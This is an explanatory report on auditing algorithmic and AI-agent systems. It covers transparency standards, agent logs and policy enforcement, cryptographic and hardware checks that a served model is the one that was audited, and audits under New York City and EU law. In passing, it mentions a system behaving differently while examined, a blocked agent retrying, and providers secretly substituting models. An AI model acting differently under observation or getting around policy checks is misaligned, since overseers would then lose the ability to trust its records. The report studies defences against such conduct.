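IEEE 7001-2021 is a technical standard that tries to make transparency testable. It defines levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the levels as running from minimally acceptable to stringent. At each level, the assessor checks only whether the system demonstrably has a given property.

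*IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on the draft by members of the group behind it, illustrates the levels with robots:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user manual | A recording device |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation | A purpose-built data logger |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you do that?" | A logger that meets an existing standard |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | A logger that also records the reasons for high-level decisions |

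The standard also covers software, and the paper names loan recommendation systems as an example. By analogy, the decision log would put the bank's system at about level 2 for investigators. To reach level 3, the system would need a recognised standard for such logs. For level 4, it could store how much each input contributed to the score, which is easy if the model is a weighted sum and much harder if it is a large neural network.

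Separate levels for each audience improve on the general promises in ethics principles, because a bank with a clear customer leaflet but no log would get visibly different results for different audiences. But a system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. *IEEE P7001* therefore says that a bare claim of compliance is misleading and that the result for every audience should be stated. The levels also describe the recorder only in general terms, so an assessor could confirm that the bank has a logger without finding out that it omits the model version.

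### When an agent takes the actions

Suppose the bank hands part of the work to an AI agent. The agent reads the application, requests a payslip, queries a credit agency, runs the scoring model and asks another agent to write the letter. One refusal now involves dozens of actions, and the auditor needs to know how they are connected. The bank's record could fail her on any of the five dimensions in *Auditable Agents*:

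| Dimension | Question | How the bank's record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It contains the query to the credit agency but not the answer |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits that a policy check blocked the first letter and the agent tried again |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for an officer's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that wrote the letter but not who assigned the task |
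| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Staff can edit entries without leaving a trace |

The paper defines measures for each dimension. For action recoverability, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and another is the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. A log that lists every action by name and nothing else would score 100 per cent on the first and close to zero on the second. The paper grades integrity on four levels: no protection, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, a hash chain, and digital signatures.

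A short proof in the paper shows why more logging does not always help. If a rule depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if the bank's log has no field for an officer's approval, the bank could store a million actions and still not know whether an officer had approved any of the letters.

An agent counts as auditable under this framework if all the main measures reach thresholds chosen for the deployment. The paper gives no guidance on choosing them, so the bank could set them low enough for its agent to pass. The framework covers only rules that software can check mechanically, such as "an officer must approve every refusal", and not rules such as a ban on misleading customers.

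Responsibility is probably the hardest dimension to record. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), existing permission systems typically keep only the most recent member of a chain of delegation. Guda and colleagues faced a related problem, because a refusal could depend on facts that several agents had found and passed on. To establish which facts had led to a decision, they had to record the messages between agents as well as each model's output.

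### Three experiments on agents' records

*Auditable Agents* sorts techniques by when they operate. *Detect* techniques inspect the code before deployment, when nobody can yet see what the agent will do. *Enforce* techniques intercept actions as they happen, so software can block them and write a protected record, but only if the actions pass through that software. *Recover* techniques reconstruct events afterwards, when it is too late to capture a field that nobody stored. The researchers tested each category with a tool they had built.

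For detection, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The researchers reason that insecure systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records and call the result a lower bound on the problem.

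The scan is fair evidence that popular agent projects neglect security, but weak evidence about their logs. It looked for security flaws, and a project can have many of these and still keep a thorough log. Only 134 of the findings were in the highest confidence tier. The researchers later scanned another project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, with a newer version of the tool. It classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions.

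The enforcement experiment, which tested a tool called Aegis, is more informative. Aegis checks each action against a policy before the agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also records the action in a signed hash chain. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions. Over 1,000 actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

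Aegis missed none of the 48 attacks, but even if they had been a random sample, its true miss rate could be as high as 6 per cent. Real attackers also adapt to the defence. Aegis recorded which agent had acted, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

The researchers' recovery method slightly alters each agent's choice of words to leave a statistical signal. An auditor with the key can use this signal to estimate which agent wrote which passage, even if the log is lost. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, its agent-level score was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, against at most 4.2 per cent for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, but the other methods scored well below that, which suggests that the test used a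 stricter measure.

This method works only if the system was set up for it in advance, because the signal has to be in the text from the start. It also identifies only who wrote a text, not whether the process complied with the rules, so an auditor might learn that the second agent wrote the refusal letter without learning whether an officer had approved it.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet audited any deployed system on all five dimensions. In the meantime, they propose an "Auditability Card" on which developers state what their system offers on each dimension and what happens if logs go missing. On their own card for Aegis, they acknowledge that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

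### Whose trail, and how much of it?

Ojewale and colleagues describe a trail that follows a model through training, approval, deployment and monitoring. *Auditable Agents* objects that this trail does not cover an agent's individual tool calls, retries and handovers. The objection is fair, but the bank would need both records. A record of actions would show what the agent did on 14 March, and the model's history would show who had approved that version of the agent and under what conditions.

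Both parts are harder to assemble when several companies are involved. The bank may use a model from one supplier and an agent from another, and neither supplier will want to share its full logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish a signed reference to the relevant log entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor could then confirm that the companies' records fit together, and ask for the confidential parts only if she needed them.

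A consensus report with contributions from more than 100 experts from 13 countries followed an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It includes auditability among ten principles for managing agents, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. The principle specifies who is responsible for each task more precisely than the two papers do. Agent developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever coordinates several agents keeps their trails consistent. Developers should also let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf.

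The Singapore principle goes further than *Auditable Agents* by calling for logs of the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. These could help the bank understand a strange action. But an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the action, whereas the bank can check a logged query to a credit agency against the agency's own record. If the bank can record either reasoning or actions, but not both, it should record the actions. The principle has no measures of its own, so it is unclear when an agent fails to meet it.

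### Storage, speed and privacy

The bank's log needs little storage. If the bank handles 1,000 applications a day and each entry is 2 kilobytes, a year's log is about 730 megabytes. Agents that store every document and line of reasoning need far more space. Ojewale and colleagues warn that busy systems can produce millions of records, too many for anyone to review without software that filters and summarises them.

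Speed depends mainly on whether the system waits until a record is safely on disk. Beshane measured this on one computer with a simple policy check:

| Method | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.001 milliseconds | About 1,700,000 |
| Signed record, not yet safely on disk | 0.14 milliseconds | About 27,000 |
| Signed record, safely on disk | 16 milliseconds | About 240 |

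With the fast method, a crash can destroy the record of an action that has already happened. The slow method could still handle about 20 million loan applications a day, so the bank has no reason to take that risk, though a large online platform might. Adding more parallel workers did not help in Beshane's test, because the entries had to stay in order and the workers had to wait for one another. The 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis may also understate the time a durable record takes, since the steps it covers do not include waiting for the disk.

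Privacy is the most difficult problem, because the log holds details of customers' finances and data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the trail and keeping the full records under stricter access rules. But Beshane notes that a hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. If the trail contained the hash of a customer's monthly income, anyone could hash every whole number up to 10,000 and see which one matched. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, then storing that number with the full record.

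Because the chain holds only hashes, the bank can also delete a customer's full record and its random number without breaking the chain. Erasing an entry would break it if the chain contained the personal data itself. After the deletion, an auditor could still confirm that the entry existed and where it belonged in the sequence, but she could no longer recompute the score, so the bank should delete the full record only after the deadline for challenging the decision has passed.

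## How can an auditor confirm that the system examined is the one in use?

A log can record the wrong model even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the invented bank's log records that model 3 scored a customer on 14 March, and an auditor finds no fault in model 3. Her finding is relevant to that customer's refusal only if model 3 really produced the score. Organisations keep changing their systems, and her audit applies only to the version she examined.

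Many US jurisdictions certify voting software before polling places may use it. But *Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll and colleagues, reports that officials have often run uncertified updates under pressure to fix bugs or add functions. A system that learns from every decision it makes also changes after it is examined, so any rule its operator discloses is immediately out of date.

People who use a language model over the internet know even less about what is running. To save money, a provider may store the model's parameters less precisely (quantization) or replace the model with a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5 but returned answers with the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A system may also be presented differently, or behave differently, while it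 is being examined.

### Committing to a model in advance

Kroll and colleagues want automated decisions to have "procedural regularity", meaning that the operator fixes a rule before knowing whom it will affect and then applies it to everyone. Anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision, and no interested party may control any random numbers used.

Their basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The bank adds a long random number to a secret file, as it can with its log entries, and publishes the hash of the two together. The hash ties the bank to the file without revealing it. For one applicant, the procedure might go like this:

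1. On 1 March the bank puts the parameters of model 3, the 10 per cent refusal threshold and the rules for blank fields into one file. It publishes a commitment to this file, A, in a newspaper.
2. On 14 March a customer applies. The model estimates her risk at 12 per cent and the bank refuses her. The refusal letter contains A, a commitment to her inputs (B) and a commitment to the score and decision (C).
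3. In June she complains to an ombudsperson, who orders the bank to hand over the three files and their random numbers.
4. The ombudsperson recomputes the hashes and runs the model on her inputs. If the hashes match and the result is 12 per cent, the refusal follows from a rule that the bank had fixed two weeks before she applied.

Suppose a manager had lowered the threshold from 15 to 10 per cent after seeing her application. The file with the new threshold would not match A, and the old file would not lead to a refusal.

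Every customer's letter contains the same commitment, A, so customers can compare letters without learning anything about the model. An auditor can also print A in her report, which ties her findings to one version of the model. When the bank switches to model 4, it has to publish a new commitment, and everyone can see that the audit does not cover the new model.

The bank can still commit to a meaningless file or lose the random number. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the authorities could then punish the bank and assume that the missing file would have counted against it, as US courts may do when a party destroys evidence. The bank must also show its model to whoever opens the commitment. If a customer who was refused never complains, nobody checks the decision.

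### Proving a result without opening the envelope

A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. It lets the bank prove that the model in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the result in C, without opening A, B or C. The bank could attach such a proof to every letter.

The method relies on random tests that a wrong calculation almost never passes. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), X has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a provider claims that W times X has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). To test this claim, a verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and computes both sides:

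- W × (X × r) = W × (17, 23) = (63, 143)
- the claimed product × r = (63, 145)

The results differ, so the claim is false; the last number should be 50. For large matrices, this test takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. If the verifier draws each random number from two billion possible values, a wrong product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

The verifier in this example sees W, which would hold the model's parameters. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover masks its answers to the random tests with other random numbers. The commitment stops the prover from changing the parameters to suit the tests. The verifier learns that the output came from the committed model, but not what the parameters are. She still has to know which model the commitment belongs to. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer of a network separately, the verifier first compares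 the commitment with the model's announced identity.

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which distributes about 50,000 residence visas a year. Programming errors caused incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Nobody could rerun a draw to check it, and publishing the list of applicants would have violated their privacy. Under the proposal, the State Department would commit to its software in advance and to every application. It would let outsiders help choose a random starting number, for example at a public ceremony, and then prove that the committed software and applications, together with that number, produce the announced winners. The department could still add invented applicants, which is harder to rule out.

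### What the proofs cost

In 2022, one research team needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by an image classifier (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, *Model Equality Testing*, 2024). Proving has become much faster since then. The figures below for GPT-2, an early language model, come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), and those for Llama-2 come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The others come from *Sable* (2026) by Solberg, who built the system that proved Qwen2.5 and also reports the speed of Anthropic's FlashProve.

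| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Sable) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Llama 4 Maverick (FlashProve) | 401 billion | The token that follows a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 |

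The times are not directly comparable, because the GPT-2 proofs ran on ordinary processors, while the proofs for the two largest models each ran on one graphics processor (GPU). Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. But such proofs are clearly now possible for large models.

The Sable proof costs 6.4 cents at public prices and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It is not zero-knowledge, so someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the parameters. Solberg therefore recommends the system for models whose parameters are already public. Each proof is about 135 megabytes, which an auditor can handle but is too large to send with every reply.

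FlashProve hides the parameters, but according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary system takes to read the same text. By default, FlashProve proves only one token rather than a whole reply.

A provider need only prove a random sample of its replies, chosen after it has sent them. Based on Sable's ratio, proving 1 per cent of replies would raise its computing costs by a little under half. If 5 per cent of replies came from another model, a random sample of 100 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that the provider could not prove.

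A more serious difficulty is that the proofs from Sable and FlashProve cover a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers. Ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds decimals, and the results vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests the system handles at once. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. An auditor who tested the original has therefore not tested the model in the proof. Solberg proposes serving customers the whole-number version, which an auditor would then have to examine.

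Song leaves the service unchanged. The provider records its computation, commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen parts are correct within rounding error. A dishonest provider could try again many times, so Song limits the chance that every check misses the wrong parts to about 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. That takes 105 checks if half the computation is wrong and 691 if a tenth is.

The default setting uses 105 checks of each of three kinds, so a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song argues that this is enough to catch the most common ways to save money, since a cheaper model would make every part of the computation wrong. That seems reasonable when a provider replaces the whole model, but not when it makes smaller changes. The method is also far from production use on large models. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, at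 a less strict security setting.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster protocol, which commits to a run of Llama-2-7B in about 6 milliseconds. It gains speed by replacing cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones. The bank should not need any of these compromises, because its model is tiny by comparison.

### Attestation by secure hardware

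Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running. They have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's administrators cannot read or alter. The auditor would hash the model and the scoring program she examined. The bank would load both into the protected area, where the processor hashes them again and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the processor has loaded what the auditor examined.

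Nvidia's recent GPUs offer this for large models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one such GPU, with and without the protection. The protection reduced output by about 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by 15 per cent with a single request.

Attestation takes much less computation than a proof and covers the model as it runs, including rounding, but the auditor has to trust the chip maker. According to Song, this means trusting that the manufacturer keeps its signing keys safe, that its built-in software is sound, and that the chip resists side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The provider must also use certain chips, which Song says do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

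Someone also has to read the software around the model, because a matching hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it sends every request to the audited model. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source server software and a reliable way to distribute model hashes. If both are available, attestation looks like the most practical choice for large models today.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

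All the methods so far depend on the provider's cooperation. Without it, an auditor who has her own copy of the model can compare its answers with the service's. This is simple for the bank's model. She can submit the same 1,000 applications to both, and if any score differs, something has changed.

Language models are harder to compare, partly because they usually generate text with some randomness. In a test with 100 questions, Cai and colleagues switched that randomness off and still never got exactly the same answers from commercial services as from their own copies of two models. An auditor therefore has to compare the overall pattern of answers.

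Gao and colleagues treat this as a test of the hypothesis that the service and the reference model produce the same distribution of texts. They collect several answers to each prompt from both, and measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sources is then

D = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

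Suppose two answers from the same source match at 6 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 4. Then D = 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. If the sources are the same, D should be close to zero. The researchers repeatedly compared the reference model with itself to find out how large D gets by chance.

In simulations, a test for altered models had a median power of 77.4 per cent against changes such as compression or watermarking. It used 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. It was much weaker at telling a version with 32-bit parameters from one with 16-bit parameters.

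In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the services did not match the model Meta had published, and some differed from it as much as an entirely different model would. Each test cost less than a dollar. The results do not show that any company was deceiving its customers, because an error in the settings can have the same effect. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

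The test did less well in later studies. When Cai and colleagues applied it to smaller models, it detected 8-bit compression in less than 20 per cent of trials, and usually in about 5 per cent, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. It did better with larger models, except when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor ranks that answer among many answers from her own copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely.

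*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as how much randomness to allow or how strongly to discourage repetition. A test that treats all such differences as suspicious accuses them wrongly. When the researchers adjusted both tests to tolerate normal settings, neither ever detected a service that answered 10 per cent of 200 requests with another model.

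Their own method calculates how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, compared with that model's typical answers. It adjusts for differences that affect all the answers together, since these probably come from settings, and then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations less likely than expected. In one comparison, the auditor would raise the alarm if more than 7 of 200 answers were over that limit.

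The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 services that the researchers classed as honest. When 10 per cent of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A test took a few minutes on a GPU and cost less than 16 cents in fees. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method almost never detected the substitution, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. This limits its usefulness to auditors, who often need to know whether a provider has switched between two similar versions.

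Outsiders can use these tests only if the developer has published the model's parameters, but an auditor with confidential access to a closed model could also use them.

### Which method for which claim?

| Method | What it establishes | What one has to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The decisions someone checks follow from a rule fixed in advance | The hash function is secure and the operator opens the commitment when ordered to | Almost nothing |
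| Zero-knowledge proof | A given output came from the committed model | The cryptography is sound and the auditor examined the version in the proof | For large models, roughly 40 to 90 times the ordinary computation |
| Hardware attestation | A processor loaded a particular model and program | The chip maker is trustworthy and someone has checked the program | About 3 to 15 per cent of output |
| Statistical comparison | The service's answers do or do not differ detectably from the reference model's | The auditor has the right reference model and knows which settings are normal | From a few cents to a dollar, plus some computing time |

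The bank could answer most questions with commitments and replayed decisions, because a supervisor can see the model in confidence. Proofs become worthwhile when customers want assurance without relying on a supervisor.

Confirming that the audited system is the one in use does not show that it is fair or safe. Suppose the bank's software still credits applicants who leave a field blank with 99 years in their job. The bank could commit to that program, prove that it produced every score and run it on attested hardware, and all the checks would succeed. Kroll and colleagues likewise note that proving a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or good policy.

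A zero-knowledge proof can show that a rule has some properties, for example that a customer's score would be the same if her gender were reversed. But if the bank's model doesn't use gender as an input, it passes this test automatically, even if it gives lower scores to women who changed jobs after parental leave. For a chatbot, the property is hard even to state, since nobody has a formula for "gives no dangerous advice" that could be used in a proof.

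## What do laws require, and what have audits under them shown?

None of these methods helps an auditor if the organisation can refuse access. Several laws now require companies to undergo audits or open their records to a regulator. Two of them, New York City's Local Law 144 and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), have been in force long enough for researchers to study the resulting audits. Under both laws, companies have strongly influenced whether an audit took place, what it measured or who conducted it.

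### Five laws compared

| Law | Who is examined | By whom | Against what standard | With what access | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Developers of systems for credit scoring, hiring and other listed uses | Usually the developer itself; regulators can check later | The Act's rules on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight | Regulators can see documents and datasets, and source code if necessary | An entry in an EU database |
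| Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | An independent firm that the platform hires each year | The Act's duties and any voluntary codes the platform has signed | Data and premises | The audit report, without confidential parts |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies that use certain hiring software | An independent auditor whom the employer hires each year | A required calculation, but no pass mark | Left to the auditor | A summary on the employer's website |
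| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | State authorities; no audit required | The Act's duties and the developer's own safety framework | Reports that the developer submits | The framework and a report on each new model |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | An independent third party, each year | The Act's duties, which include a safety framework that the developer writes | Access under rules in the Act | Audit results, under rules in the Act |

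Under the AI Act, the invented bank's model is a high-risk system. The bank must write technical documentation covering the model's purpose, design choices, training data, tests and human oversight, then check its own compliance and sign a declaration. The Act does not require anyone outside the bank to audit the model. Outside bodies assess only a minority of high-risk systems, mainly some biometric ones and AI in products that already need outside certification. The bank's financial supervisor can demand the documentation and the datasets. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge compliance and its other checks have not been enough.

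These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already in use by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so a bank could avoid the Act for years by continuing to use an old model without such changes. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

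### How an employer could decide that the law did not apply

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. An employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 but could still face a claim under discrimination law.

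Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software. The city's rules cover a tool that scores, ranks or classifies candidates only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

The law would not apply to an employer that gave the software's score a weight of 40 per cent and an interview 60 per cent, and never used the score to overrule anyone. It would apply if the employer split the interview into two parts worth 30 per cent each, because the score would then be the heaviest criterion, although little would have changed for the candidates. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's judgement.

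### What employers posted

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated job seeker might. They found 18 audits (5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices (3 per cent). Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers posted both.

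The 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. They may use no such software, have judged it out of scope, still be looking for an auditor, or have decided not to publish their audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to, "null compliance". When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

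The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University's graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They may also have missed some audits. But the law is meant to inform job seekers, and an audit that a trained student cannot find in half an hour is unlikely to inform many of them.

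Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. At the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring such a case. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that mark, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This is what one would expect to see if employers hid bad results, but it doesn't prove that they did.

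### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found a larger collection, 116 audits in 44 reports, which looks less favourable. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. The figure suggests that a fair number of employers were willing to publish unflattering results.

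Whether the figures were right is another matter. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. Let *a* be the number of women known to have applied, *s* the number of them that the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants of unknown sex. If all the unknown applicants were women, the selection rate for women would be between

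s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a reported ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 45/140 to 85/140, and the ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21. When the researchers put all the missing people in one group in this way, 70 per cent of the ratios in the audits that gave the necessary numbers could have been below 0.8. They accept that this assumption is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the others, the share fell to 28 per cent.

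The required calculation can also miss a disparity in who gets an interview. For tools that score candidates, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median, but an employer may interview only those near the top. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the women's interview rate is 0.43 times the men's, but the audit would not show this.

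Employers and auditors had even more freedom in choosing the data. An employer may pool its data with other users of the same software, so the audit it posts may include few or none of its own applicants. If there are too few real cases, the auditor may use test data. About 16 per cent of the reports did so, and one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores gave no information about the tool. Cen and Alur attribute part of the problem to the rules, which let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

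### What the Comptroller found

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's department relied on complaints, but job seekers can seldom tell whether a tool falls under the law, and complaints they did make could be lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances in the same audits. The department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

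Nobody has tested the 17 potential violations in court. Still, such a wide gap between two reviews of the same documents means that for two years an employer could post a defective audit with little risk. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

Enforcement may be increasing. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. But more enforcement would not solve the problem of scope, because an inspector would still have to find out how much weight an employer gives a score.

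### How auditors chose their standards under the DSA

The Commission names the platforms that need an audit under the DSA, so the scope is clear. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes what the Act requires. The platform must pay for a yearly audit and give the auditor access to data and premises. The auditor must have technical expertise and no conflict of interest, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The report must set out the method, the findings and, where necessary, recommendations.

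The Act is much less clear about how much evidence an auditor needs. The Commission's detailed rules say that evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, which leaves most of the decision to professional judgement. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four first-round reports, by Ernst & Young (EY) on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and by KPMG on TikTok. The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard. It tells them to inspect documents, question staff and repeat procedures, but it does not say how to test a recommendation algorithm. They checked the same duties in quite different ways:

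| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | The auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | The auditor confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach | The auditor lacked evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Protect minors, including from ads based on profiling | The auditor reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, but gave no figure | The auditor accepted the age that users state | The auditor gave no opinion on the general duty because the Commission was investigating |
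| Do not target ads with sensitive data, such as health | Advertisers cannot select such data | Advertisers are responsible for their data by contract | Software blocks ads that contain forbidden keywords |

The checks in the last row would miss an advertiser that reaches the same people indirectly, for instance by targeting an interest most of them share. The evidence on Facebook and Instagram in the second row is weak because a 14-year-old can claim to be 18.

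Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube got positive ones on claims without supporting statistics. TikTok's auditor may have been stricter, but a reader might conclude that TikTok complied less. The researchers saw only the public reports, so YouTube's auditor, EY, may have given its accuracy figures in a confidential annex. That would improve the audit but would not help anyone who has to rely on the public version.

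They propose that auditors also simulate users, much as in the sock puppet audits described earlier. An auditor could create some accounts that behave like teenagers and others that behave like adults, then compare the ads they receive. This would test what the system does, rather than what the platform says it does. The two can differ greatly. In a study they cite, TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

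Other duties are similarly loose. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers declare that a post is advertising. Auditors judged all eight compliant, although they understood the duty differently and tested compliance with varying rigour. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that the platforms themselves supplied some of the benchmarks.

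### What the DSA audits found

According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every first-round audit report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, and only Stripchat received a fully positive one.

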